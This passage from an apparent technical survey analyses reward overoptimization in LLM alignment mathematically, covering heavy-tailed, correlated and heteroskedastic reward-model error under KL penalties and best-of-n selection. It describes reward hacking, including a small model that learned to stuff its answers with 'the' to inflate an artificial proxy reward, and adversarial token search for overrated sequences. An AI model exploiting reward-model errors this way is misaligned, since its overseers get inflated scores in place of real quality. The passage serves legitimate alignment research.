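Tails can be dangerous even when they fall faster than any power law. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers such tails, of the form exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1. Its selection rule takes the largest of n draws with probability about 1/log n and otherwise picks one at random. As n grows, the KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the draws stays bounded, but the average chosen value goes to infinity.

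### Bounded scores and a limited KL budget

A language model's scores are bounded in practice, so independent error factors out exactly, however extreme it is. Heavy tails then do harm by using up the KL budget. Suppose V is close to standard normal and independent of the error, which is 1,000 for one answer in a million and zero for the rest.

At β = 1, training raises the average of V by 1, just as perfect scores would. But nearly every answer now has the huge error, which accounts for 13.8 of the 14.3 nats of KL divergence. If the developer adjusts β to hold the KL divergence at 0.5 nats, β rises to about 92. The overrated answers then make up 5% of the output, and the average of V rises by 0.011, compared with 1 for perfect scores at the same KL divergence.

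Kwa and colleagues expected little gain in utility when KL divergence is capped, for a related reason. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits extreme errors, and how large those errors are. Once the average reward is large, lowering quality reduces the divergence with little loss of reward, while exploiting errors less often would reduce the reward much more.

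They also trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with a KL target of 0.5. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed 10⁹. This shows that a standard training algorithm can find such errors, but it doesn't test the independent case, because text made up mostly of "the" is bad, so the error depends on quality.

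The low-KL policies in Theorems 1 and 3 are only some of the possible outcomes of training. Many policies achieve enormous reward when the objective has no maximum, and which of them training reaches depends on its dynamics. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow without limit, which could let V grow too. They point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the failure, and that clipping the reward would have prevented it in their own experiment.

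Clipping has a drawback when true utility is itself heavy-tailed. In the paper's example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Very wide bounds also help less, as the error of 1,000 above shows.

### Selecting answers above a threshold

Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a cruder form of optimization, picking at random among answers with U ≥ t. The divergence of this policy is −log P(U ≥ t), which increases as t rises, unlike in the c/t construction.

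An answer with utility v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v. How much selection favors good answers therefore depends on how quickly the error's tail falls between t − v and t. If the error has the tail x⁻³ and the threshold is 1,000, an answer with V = 2 is only (1000/998)³ ≈ 1.006 times as likely to pass as one with V = 0. With standard normal error and a threshold of just 10, it is about 80 million times as likely.

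Theorem 5 generalizes the power-law case. It assumes that X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent draws from a subexponential distribution is very large, one of them usually accounts for almost all of it. The theorem also assumes that the tail of V is lighter than that of X by somewhat more than a factor of t. Under these assumptions, the average of V among the selected answers returns to its average under the reference policy as t grows. If V has the heavier tail instead, the roles of X and V swap, and selection favors high-quality answers.

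Theorem 6 covers error whose tail satisfies P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) → 0, as normal and bounded error do. Average utility then grows without limit if V has no upper bound. Exponential error fails this condition because the ratio stays at e^(−r). With exponential error, an answer with utility v is e^(rv) times as likely to pass as one with utility 0, whatever the threshold, so selection has the same effect on V as a KL penalty with η = r. For a standard normal V and r = 1, average utility approaches 1, the same upper limit as under the KL penalty.

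When the error is heavy-tailed, a low-KL policy and selection above a high threshold can both leave average utility V unchanged, but for different reasons. The low-KL policy gives almost the same answers as before, so this result does not depend on how error and quality are related. Selection changes nearly every answer, and average V stays the same only because the error that got these answers selected is independent of their quality. If overrated answers tended to be bad, selection could leave V much lower than no training would.

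With heavy-tailed error, the calibration curve m(u) also rises and then falls, because moderately high scores reflect some quality but extremely high ones are almost entirely error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that power-law error can make the measure negatively correlated with the goal among the selected candidates. It warns that even when the overall correlation is 0.9, keeping less than about the top half may be counterproductive. With normal error, the correlation only weakens slowly as selection gets stricter.

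Kwa and colleagues saw the same reversal in simulated best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536 and 100 trials per setting. They drew V and X independently and gave V twice the standard deviation of X, except where the error's variance was infinite. With normal error, V rose steadily with n. With lognormal or Student t error, V rose and then fell in all six combinations, and in five of them it began to fall when n was roughly 100 to 1,000. With Lévy error, which is extremely heavy-tailed, V never rose noticeably above its starting point.

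Zhang and colleagues prove that, for tails of the form exp(−x^θ), the average proxy reward under best-of-n sampling grows no faster than a power of log n. This bound does not guarantee any gain in V. In the simulations above, lognormal error could reverse the gains even though the KL divergence of best-of-1,000 from the base policy is only 5.9 nats.

### How heavy the tails of real reward models are

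Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models that had done fairly well on a standard benchmark, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama 2 7B.

The Pythia scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and included an outlier, but were consistent with a light tail. The paper gave more weight to the results for Llama's texts because nobody starts training from a model that writes random tokens.

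Another experiment used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient to search for extreme scores, which sampling rarely finds. This method, developed to find inputs that break a model's safety training, repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found for Starling scored only 2.24, and Llama's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same divergence, the policy could instead give only answers from the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 of Llama's.

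These results concern the tail of the score U. A light-tailed U suggests that the error X is also light-tailed, but heavy tails in X and the true quality V could in principle cancel out. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

Newer reward models show similar tails on ordinary text. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to complete partial solutions to competition mathematics problems, and scored the completions with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. In two cases with 5,000 completions each, a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999, and the full distributions less well, with values of 0.985 and 0.971. Nine other cases looked similar. But a sample of 5,000 provides little evidence about errors that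 occur once in a million answers, which are the ones a c/t policy would exploit.

The same reward model behaved differently when Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to search for token sequences that the reward model overrated. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than that of a normal distribution. This shows that a tail measured on the reference policy's answers may not describe the tail that appears during training. It does not establish a heavy tail in the sense of the theorems, because an exponential tail is also heavier than a normal one.

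Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) examines the tail index, which is zero for exponential decline, positive for power laws and negative for a hard upper limit. With toxicity scores for 2,000 completions per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 completions per condition, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916. Even these were misleading, because the scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, the estimates for four models lay between −0.18 and 0.

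Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model of the tail nor checked whether their estimates were stable. Their sample was large enough to detect a strong power law. By the formula Zhou uses, the top 5% of 16,000 scores would determine an index near zero to within about 0.07. But the lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed and also has an index of zero, so even a precise estimate near zero would not show whether the tail is heavy.

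The tail may also differ between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated it separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers each, and found wide variation. But they scaled the scores to between 0 and 1, and by a "heavy tail" they mean that many answers score close to the maximum. Their results don't show whether any prompt has the rare, enormous errors that make a KL penalty ineffective.

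If the error in these reward models is light-tailed and independent of quality, harder optimization should keep improving true utility. Gao and colleagues had already observed the opposite in training, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because error and quality are not independent.

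## How correlation between error and quality changes the optimum

When error depends on quality, the factor exp(ηX) in the tilted policy weights good and bad answers differently on average. Training can then raise true utility V faster or more slowly than perfect scores would, or even lower it. Three exact formulas describe the effect for any distribution of V and X among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, provided Z and the other averages in them are finite. If V and X are jointly normal, the formulas reduce to expressions in two variances and a covariance.

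### How training reshapes the distribution of quality

Let E0 denote an average over the reference policy's answers, and let p0(v) be the probability or density of utility v among them. The tilted policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηV)·exp(ηX)/Z. Summing over all the answers with V = v gives

pη(v) = p0(v)·exp(ηv)·E0[exp(ηX) | V = v]/Z.

The whole effect of the error is in the average of exp(ηX), which would be absent if we trained on V itself. If X is independent of V, this average is the same at every v and cancels. If the average rises with v, training favors good answers more strongly than it would with perfect scores at the same penalty weight β, and if it falls, less strongly.

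In the example about the color of the sky, only the confident wrong answer (V = 0) has an error, which is 4 points. The average is therefore exp(4η) at V = 0 and 1 at the other two levels. At η = 1, the wrong answer's weight relative to the other answers is 55 times what it would be with perfect scores.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compare training on the proxy with training on true utility at the same β. Rearranged, their result is that using the proxy changes the average of V by

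Cov(V, exp(ηX))/E[exp(ηX)],

where both terms refer to the policy trained on V. They treat the change as a loss, and conclude that it grows exponentially as β falls. It is a gain, however, if exp(ηX) and V have a positive covariance. They also prove that averaging many reward models removes the loss, but they assume that the models are right on average, and they leave biases that all the models share to future work.

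### Why utility can rise first and fall later

The second formula gives the rate at which true utility changes as optimization gets harder. Let Eη be an average over the tilted policy's answers. For any property f of an answer,

Eη[f] = E0[f·exp(ηU)]/E0[exp(ηU)].

Differentiating this quotient with respect to η gives Eη[fU] − Eη[f]·Eη[U], which is the covariance of f and U under the tilted policy. For f = U it is the variance of U, so the proxy reward never falls. For f = V it is

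dEη[V]/dη = Covη(V, U) = Varη(V) + Covη(V, X).

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses the same covariances to state when a proxy improves while true value stalls or declines. True utility falls only when Covη(V, X) is below −Varη(V), so a negative correlation between error and quality isn't enough. The slope of error on quality must be below −1, which means that an answer one point better in quality loses more than one point to error on average and gets a lower proxy score.

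The variance and covariance must be calculated under the current policy, and both change during training. Their values in the sky example are as follows.

| η | Var(V) | Cov(V, X) | Rate of change of average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | −0.33 | +0.70 |
| 0.83 | 1.59 | −1.59 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.22 | −2.94 | −0.72 |

A developer who measured the covariance before training would find it mildly negative and expect slower progress. By η = 2, the wrong answer has become common, and the covariance is nine times as large.

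The total change in V, unlike its rate of change, depends only on the reference policy's answers. Because the weights w = exp(ηU)/Z average one under the reference policy, Eη[V] − E0[V] equals Cov0(V, w). Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this identity and apply it to samples to predict the results of training. When they used it on the reward model's own scores, fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt were typically enough, but they needed more at small β, where a few rare answers carry most of the weight.

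### What the calibration curve determines

Answers with the same score u all get the same factor exp(ηu). Training changes how common that score is, but not the mix of answers that receive it, so their average true utility stays at m(u), the value of the calibration curve. It follows that

Eη[V] = Eη[m(U)] and dEη[V]/dη = Covη(m(U), U).

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) write the slope in the same way in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. Two reward models with the same score distribution and calibration curve lead to the same average utility at every η, even if their errors depend on quality in different ways.

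If m(u) never falls as u rises, Covη(m(U), U) cannot be negative under any policy, so harder optimization never lowers average utility, even without independence. If m(u) is lower at the highest scores than at moderate ones, enough optimization will undo some of the earlier gains. This happens in the sky example, where m(1) = 1, m(3) = 3 and m(4) = 0.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) states that true reward either changes in one direction throughout or has exactly one "sweet spot". For a tilted policy, this holds if the calibration curve changes direction at most once, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose that answers with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 have true utilities 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities of about 99%, 1%, one in a million and one in a trillion. Average utility is then 0.83 at tilt strength η = 7, 0.17 at η = 11.5 and 0.90 at η = 16. A developer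 who stops at the first decline may miss a later improvement, although such an extreme case is probably uncommon.

Even when the average error is small, optimization can lower true utility if the calibration curve falls at rare scores. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a language model that nearly always gives a good answer, with true utility V = 0 and score U = 0, but occasionally gives a bad one, with V = −1 and a positive score. If the bad answers score 1 and make up 0.1% of the output, the mean squared error is only 0.004. But bad answers reach half of the output at η = 6.9, at a KL divergence of 2.8 nats, and 96% at η = 10. True utility falls from the start, though very slowly at first, with an initial slope of only −0.001.

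### Jointly normal quality and error

Suppose that V and X are jointly normal, with Var(V) = a, Var(X) = b and Cov(V, X) = c. Among answers of quality v, the error is then normal, with a mean that has slope c/a in v and a variance that is the same at every v. The average of exp(ηX) is therefore proportional to exp(ηcv/a), and

pη(v) ∝ p0(v)·exp(η(1 + c/a)v).

Training on U thus has the same effect on quality as training on V with η multiplied by 1 + c/a. Since tilting a normal variable raises its mean by η times its variance,

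gain in V = η(1 + c/a)·a = η(a + c).

Optimization does harm if c < −a. Because c is a covariance, |c| cannot exceed √(ab), so this requires b > a, meaning the error varies more than the quality does.

The proxy score has variance a + b + 2c, so it gains η(a + b + 2c) at a cost of η²(a + b + 2c)/2 nats. Eliminating η gives

gain in V = (a + c)/√(a + b + 2c) · √(2KL).

The gain in V divided by the gain in U is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), the reliability ratio λ. The calibration curve is a straight line with slope λ.

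The table shows five reward models at a KL divergence of 8 nats, where a perfect one would gain 4.00 in both V and U.

| Error | a | b | c | λ | Gain in V | Gain in U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | +2.83 | +5.66 |
| Optimal prediction | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.00 | +2.83 | +2.83 |
| Classical, larger | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | +1.79 | +8.94 |
| Positively correlated | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.31 | +3.54 | +11.31 |
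| Negatively correlated | 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 | −1.41 | +5.66 |

Optimal prediction error and classical error with b = 1 give the same true gain because the score has a correlation of 0.71 with quality in both cases. At a given KL divergence, the gain in V is that correlation times SD(V)·√(2KL). The proxy reward estimates this gain correctly under optimal prediction error but overstates it by a factor of two under classical error.

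Classical error with b = 1 and the negatively correlated error both give scores with a variance of 2, so the proxy reward rises along the same curve. But optimizing against the first improves the answers, while optimizing against the second makes them worse. A developer who watched only proxy reward and KL divergence during training could not tell the two cases apart.

In the normal case, V also never rises and then falls. Tilting shifts the distribution without changing its variances or covariances, so Covη(V, U) stays at a + c for every η. A negative correlation alone therefore cannot explain overoptimization that begins after an initial improvement. That requires a calibration curve that bends, which is possible only when the distribution is not jointly normal.

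Choi and colleagues calculate the first effect of such a departure. For small KL divergences they find

gain in V ≈ A·√KL + B·KL, with A = √2·Cov(V, U)/SD(U).

The term in A is the normal formula. Writing z for the standardized score and V̄ for V minus its mean, the other coefficient is

B = E0[V̄z²] − (2/3)·E0[V̄z]·E0[z³].

B is zero in the normal case. It tends to be negative if answers with extreme scores are worse than average, or if the score is skewed to the right. In the sky example, A is 0.93 and B is −0.28. At 0.15 nats the approximation gives a gain of 0.32, close to the true 0.30. At 1.27 nats it still gives a gain of 0.70, but utility has actually fallen by 0.20. Choi and colleagues use the approximation only up to 0.10 nats.

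They tested it on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, estimating A and B from 30% of the rated texts and predicting the gain on the rest. The predictions were more accurate than those of a formula that assumes zero covariance between error and quality. That formula also lacks the term in B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the covariance.

### Whether positive correlation helps

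A positive covariance between error and quality increases the gain in V at a fixed β, but it looks less useful, or even harmful, if a different quantity is held fixed. The next table covers two pairs of variances. Its last column gives the gain in V minus β times the KL divergence, which is the objective a designer would want to maximize if the penalty reflects a real disadvantage of moving away from the reference policy.

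| a | b | c | Gain in V at β = 1 | Gain in V at 8 nats | Gain in V when U has gained 4 | Gain in V minus KL penalty at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.50 | 7.07 | 5.00 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 7.16 | 3.20 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.50 | 7.78 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.50 | −1.41 | −1.00 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.79 | 0.80 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.50 | 3.54 | 1.25 | −1.5 |

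At fixed β, the gain is η(a + c), which always rises with c. Part of this rise is an effect of scale, because judges who overrate good answers and underrate bad ones stretch the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also notes that stretching the scores is equivalent to lowering β.

Fixing the KL divergence removes the effect of scale. The derivative of (a + c)/√(a + b + 2c) with respect to c has the same sign as b + c, so a higher covariance helps if c > −b. Below −b, which is possible only if b < a, a more negative covariance helps because it brings the score closer to a scaled-down copy of true utility. For a given error variance b < a, the error is least useful when c = −b, which is the covariance that results when a reward model lacks information and predicts utility optimally. Adding noise to these predictions would lower the true gain further, but it would also change b, so the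 comparison at fixed b does not show that optimal predictions are bad scores.

For a fixed proxy gain, the gain in V is proportional to λ, and the derivative of λ with respect to c has the sign of b − a. So when quality varies more than error, positive correlation reduces the true gain, because more of the rise in the score is error. When error varies more than quality, positive correlation increases the true gain.

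The covariance has no effect on the penalized objective. It adds ηc to both the gain in V and the KL penalty, so the two cancel and the objective is η(a − b)/2. With error-free scores it would be ηa/2, so the error causes a loss of ηb/2 whatever its correlation with quality. A general bound by Dandapanthula and colleagues has a similar form, limiting this loss to η/2 times the variance of the error, multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor is larger when the answers used to measure the variance poorly cover the policies that training might produce.

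Training improves the penalized objective only if a > b, or equivalently λ > 1/2. In Landesberg's study, λ was about 0.40 for GPT-5's scores within prompts. If those scores and labels were jointly normal, training on the scores would raise true utility, but by less than the KL penalty at the same β.

These figures describe the exact optimum. In tests on summarization and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling came close to the highest possible proxy reward at each KL divergence, while the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. Choi and colleagues trained a model with direct preference optimization and got about half the quality gain that the tilted policy would give at the same divergence. The formulas for a fixed KL divergence should therefore fit best-of-n sampling better than reinforcement learning.

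### Selection above a threshold and the grades of Goodhart's law

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependent error under selection above a rising threshold t instead of a KL penalty, and distinguishes four outcomes.

| Grade | Average V among the selected answers | Correlation of U and V among them |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
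| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Any |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Any |

Their theorem covers jointly normal V and X with Var(V) > Var(X). For large t,

E[V | U > t] ≈ (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · t = λt.

The outcome is benign because average utility grows without limit, even though the correlation between U and V among the selected answers goes to zero. They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of Goodhart's law for light-tailed variables.

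The conclusion depends on the condition a > b, which rules out harm from the start because harm requires b > a. The proof in the appendix works without this condition, and the formula also holds for the negatively correlated error with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. In that case λ is −0.25, so the average utility of the selected answers falls without limit, which is a strong outcome. If c = −a, selection leaves average utility unchanged, which is a weak outcome.

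The condition is also stricter than necessary, because a + c can be positive even when b > a. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5's scores had a λ below 1/2 and so failed the condition, but they were still positively correlated with quality.

Majka and El-Mhamdi report that negative covariance raises the expected goal at a given threshold and that positive covariance lowers it. When the covariance is negative, the error tends to be low for good answers, so an answer must be especially good to pass the threshold. This result, too, holds only for a > b. When b > a, the effect of the covariance on λ reverses, as in the lower half of the table above.

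The correlation vanishes because answers are selected by a threshold, not because of how error relates to quality. For classical error with a = b = 1, the correlation between U and V is 0.71. Among answers that score more than four standard deviations above the mean, it is about 0.21, because their scores are all similar. Under a KL penalty, the tilted policy keeps the full spread of scores and the correlation of 0.71, so the same reward model would get the grade "no Goodhart".

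Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example of a strong outcome with heavy-tailed error. True utility has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the chance of an error larger than x, for x ≥ 1, is

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v(x^k − 1)).

Very large errors therefore occur almost only when v is close to zero. Averaged over all answers, the error has the power-law tail x^(−k). Among answers with U > t, average utility is approximately t^(−k), or 0.01 for k = 2 and t = 10. With independent error of the same distribution and k > 1, average utility would return to its original value of 1. A larger k makes the tail lighter but makes average utility fall faster as t increases, because in this example k also determines how strongly large errors are associated with bad answers.

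### A guarantee that does not need independence

A bound on how far training can raise the average error gives a bound on the harm. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves one for any sub-Gaussian quantity, meaning one whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For the error X with parameter s, the condition is

log E0[exp(k(X − E0[X]))] ≤ k²s²/2 for every number k.

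The argument that limits how far a low-KL policy can raise V works equally well for the error, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use it for rewards. With the condition above in place of normality, it shows that the gain in X is at most s·√(2KL). Since U = V + X,

gain in V ≥ gain in U − s·√(2KL).

The bound holds for any policy, including one that is not fully optimized, and for any relation between error and quality. A developer can observe the gain in U and estimate the KL divergence, so s is the only unknown.

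For normal error, s is the standard deviation √b, and the gain in U under the tilted policy is √(a + b + 2c)·√(2KL). The guaranteed gain is positive only if a + b + 2c > b, or c > −a/2. Training helps whenever c > −a, so for c between −a and −a/2 it helps even though the bound doesn't guarantee a gain. At 8 nats, for classical error with a = b = 1, the bound guarantees a gain of 1.66, and the true gain is 2.83. For the optimal prediction error in the first table, it guarantees zero, although the true gain is also 2.83. The bound is most accurate for the positively correlated error, where it guarantees 3.31 and the true gain is 3.54.

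*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* also derives an upper limit on the gain in V:

gain in V ≤ gain in U − (1/η)·log E[exp(η(X − E0[X]))],

where E is an average over the policy trained on true utility. In the normal case the right-hand side is η(a + c + b/2), which is too high by ηb/2. For the negatively correlated error at 8 nats, it allows a gain of 4.24 when utility actually falls by 1.41. The limit shows how overrating reduces the true gain, but it can miss harm completely.

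The parameter s of the lower bound can be much larger than the standard deviation of the error if large errors are rare. In the example with 0.1% bad answers, the error is 2 for those answers and zero for the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.06, but the smallest valid s is 0.54. Once bad answers make up half of the output, the proxy has gained 0.50 and true utility has fallen by 0.50. With s = 0.54, the bound correctly allows a fall of up to 0.76. A developer who used the standard deviation instead would calculate a guaranteed improvement of 0.35.

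## Error that is unbiased but larger for some answers than for others

A reward model can be right on average at every level of quality and still make larger errors on some answers than on others. It might score clear, correct answers consistently but overrate some flawed answers because it misses their mistakes and underrate others because of clumsy wording. Statisticians call such error heteroskedastic. Its covariance with quality is zero, so it passes the usual test for classical error, but it can still cause harm under optimization.

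### Why accuracy matters more as optimization gets harder

Suppose that, among the reference policy's answers of quality v, the error is normal with mean zero and variance s²(v). The average of exp(ηX) at that quality is then exp(η²s²(v)/2), and the density formula for V becomes

pη(v) ∝ p0(v)·exp(ηv + η²s²(v)/2).

The effects of overrating and underrating answers do not cancel. At η = 1, overrating an answer by two points multiplies its weight by 7.4, while underrating it by two points multiplies its weight by 0.14. These factors average 3.8, so a group with such errors gains weight relative to a group of the same quality without them.

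In the exponent, the quality term grows in proportion to η and the error variance term in proportion to η². Weak optimization therefore mostly favors good answers, while strong optimization favors the answers that the reward model scores least accurately.

In an invented example, half of the answers are good (V = 1, with an error standard deviation of 0.5) and half are bad (V = 0, with a standard deviation of 2). Training changes the log-odds of a good answer by

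η − (4 − 0.25)η²/2 = η − 1.875η².

This is largest at η = 1/3.75 and returns to zero at η = 1/1.875.

| β | η | KL (nats) | Average U | Share of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 50.0% |
| 3.75 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 53.3% |
| 1.875 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.54 | 3.19 | 29.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.64 | 7.97 | 0.4% |

If the errors were the same size for good and bad answers, 73% of answers at β = 1 would be good. If we swap the two standard deviations, so that the reward model is less accurate on good answers, 95% would be good.

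The error is uncorrelated with quality only under the reference policy. Tilting a normal error with variance s² raises its mean to ηs², so at β = 1 the reward model overrates the trained policy's good answers by 0.25 on average and the bad ones by 4. The slope of error on quality is −3.75η. True utility starts to fall when this slope drops below −1, at η = 0.27, which is the peak in the table.

A developer could find the problem in advance by looking at squared errors. For unbiased error and small η,

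gain in V ≈ η·Var(V) + (η²/2)·(E0[(V − E0[V])³] + Cov0(V, X²)).

The third moment is zero here because good and bad answers are equally common. The covariance of quality with squared error is −0.94, so the formula gives 0.25η − 0.47η², which peaks at the correct η. At η = 1 it predicts a loss of 0.22, and the true loss is 0.21.

The calibration curve also bends downward at high scores. Of the answers that score 1.07, 82% are good, compared with 47% of those that score 2 and 0.4% of those that score 3. The share falls because errors large enough to produce very high scores are more common among bad answers.

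### Noise that changes with every scoring

A judge may also score the same answer differently each time. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) models each prompt-answer pair as having its own unknown mean score and variance, and studies how to divide a limited number of queries among the pairs to keep the worst estimation error small.

Zero-mean noise that is redrawn each time an answer is scored does not change the exact optimum of KL-regularized training, even if the noise is larger for some answers than for others. The objective uses each answer's average score, which this noise leaves unchanged. The noise can still slow training. The formulas above apply to errors that recur every time an answer is scored, such as when the network always misses the same mistake. Best-of-n sampling usually scores each candidate once and picks the highest score, so both kinds of error affect its choice in the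 same way.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates a separate noise variance for each answer in a sampled group. It subtracts the average of these from the variance of the group's scores to estimate how much the true rewards differ. This works for errors of unequal size as long as they are uncorrelated with quality, but the average does not show which answers have the larger errors. In the example above, the score variance is 2.375 and the average noise variance is 2.125 whether the good or the bad answers have the larger errors, yet hard optimization helps in one case and harms in the other.

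### Best-of-n sampling finds the noisiest level of quality

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a similar result for best-of-n sampling. They assume that true utility is bounded and that the error is normal with mean zero at every level of utility. The error's standard deviation s(v) must vary continuously with utility v and be largest at a single level that the reference policy's answers can reach. As n grows, the average utility of the chosen answer approaches that level. If the level is below the reference policy's average, best-of-n with a large enough n does worse on average than picking one of the policy's answers at random.

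The proof compares how well different levels of quality explain a very high score u. Apart from terms that do not involve u, the logarithm of the density of score u at quality v is

−u²/(2s²(v)) + uv/s²(v).

The u² term depends on quality only through the standard deviation, while v itself first appears in the u term. For high enough scores, any difference in standard deviation therefore outweighs any difference in quality. If the standard deviations are equal, the u² term is the same for all answers, and the u term favors the best ones.

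Gui and colleagues also ran simulations with utilities spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. The error's standard deviation changed by a factor of about 7.4 from one end to the other, and they adjusted its overall size to give six correlations of score with quality, between 0.5 and 0.95. When the better answers had the larger errors, utility was highest at n = 512, the largest value they tried, for all six correlations. When the worse answers had the larger errors, utility rose and then fell for four of the six. It peaked at n = 4 for a correlation of 0.5 and at n = 32 for a correlation of 0.8. For the correlation of 0.5, utility fell by 1.94 from a peak that could be no higher than 1.73, so best-of-512 did worse than a random choice, which has an average utility of zero.

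At a correlation of 0.8, the score still had a rank accuracy of 82.8%, so benchmarks that count how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers could miss the problem. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, no decline appeared by n = 512, though the theorem implies one at larger n.

The evidence from real reward models is less clear. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer, and all six involved a set of programming problems. With three of these reward models, best-of-32 did 8 to 17 percentage points worse than a random choice. But these three had rank accuracies of only 39% to 48%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem. The experiment also does not separate unequal error variance from other reasons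 a reward model might overrate wrong programs.

### Kwa's counterexample and its limit

Kwa and colleagues give an example to show that unbiased, light-tailed error is not enough for their guarantee about selection above a threshold. True quality V is standard normal, and the reward model's score U is V plus an error. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. They state that the average of V among answers with U ≥ t goes to 0 as t grows, but it actually goes to 1.

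An answer can pass a high threshold t in two ways. If V is outside the band from −1 to 1, there is no error, so V must be at least t. The probability of this falls roughly as exp(−t²/2). If V is inside the band, the error must be at least t − V, and for V near 1 the probability of this falls roughly as exp(−(t − 1)²/8). The second probability falls much more slowly, so at high thresholds almost all of the selected answers come from the band.

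Within the band, the density of V among the selected answers is roughly proportional to

exp(−v²/2)·exp(−(t − v)²/8) ∝ exp(−5v²/8 + tv/4).

The factor exp(tv/4) gives increasing weight to high values of v as t grows, so V concentrates at the top of the band. At t = 10, an answer with V = 1 is about 180 times as likely to pass as one with V = −1, because the error it needs is two points smaller. The limit could be 0 only if all answers in the band were about equally likely to pass.

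| Threshold t | Average V, error only in the band | Average V, independent error with variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20.0 |

The main conclusion still holds after the correction. V grows without limit under independent error, but it does not grow past 1 when the error is removed from all answers outside the band. At a low threshold, though, the removal helps because there is less error overall. The effect on V is similar under a KL penalty. At η = 2, V averages 0.49, compared with 2 for independent error.

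The limit depends on where the inaccurate answers are. If the band ran from −3 to −1, the quality of the selected answers would approach −1, which is worse than the reference policy's average of 0. Whether there is a limit at all depends on the size of the error. If the error's variance inside the band were below 1, large errors would be rarer than equally large values of V, and V would grow without bound.

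In the discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that preceded the paper, the authors wrote that they knew of no simple assumption about dependence that would make V go to minus infinity.

Selecting for high scores can favor bad answers when the error is unbiased but larger for those answers. Suppose true quality V is standard normal, answers with V above zero are scored without error, and an answer with V = −w has a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation w. An answer that bad occurs with probability roughly exp(−w²/2), and its error is large enough to bring it to a high score t with probability roughly exp(−t²/(2w²)). The product is largest at w = √t, where it is about exp(−t), far more than the exp(−t²/2) for an accurately scored answer with V = t. The average of V among the selected answers is therefore about −√t, which falls without limit as t increases.

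### When the worst answers have heavy-tailed errors

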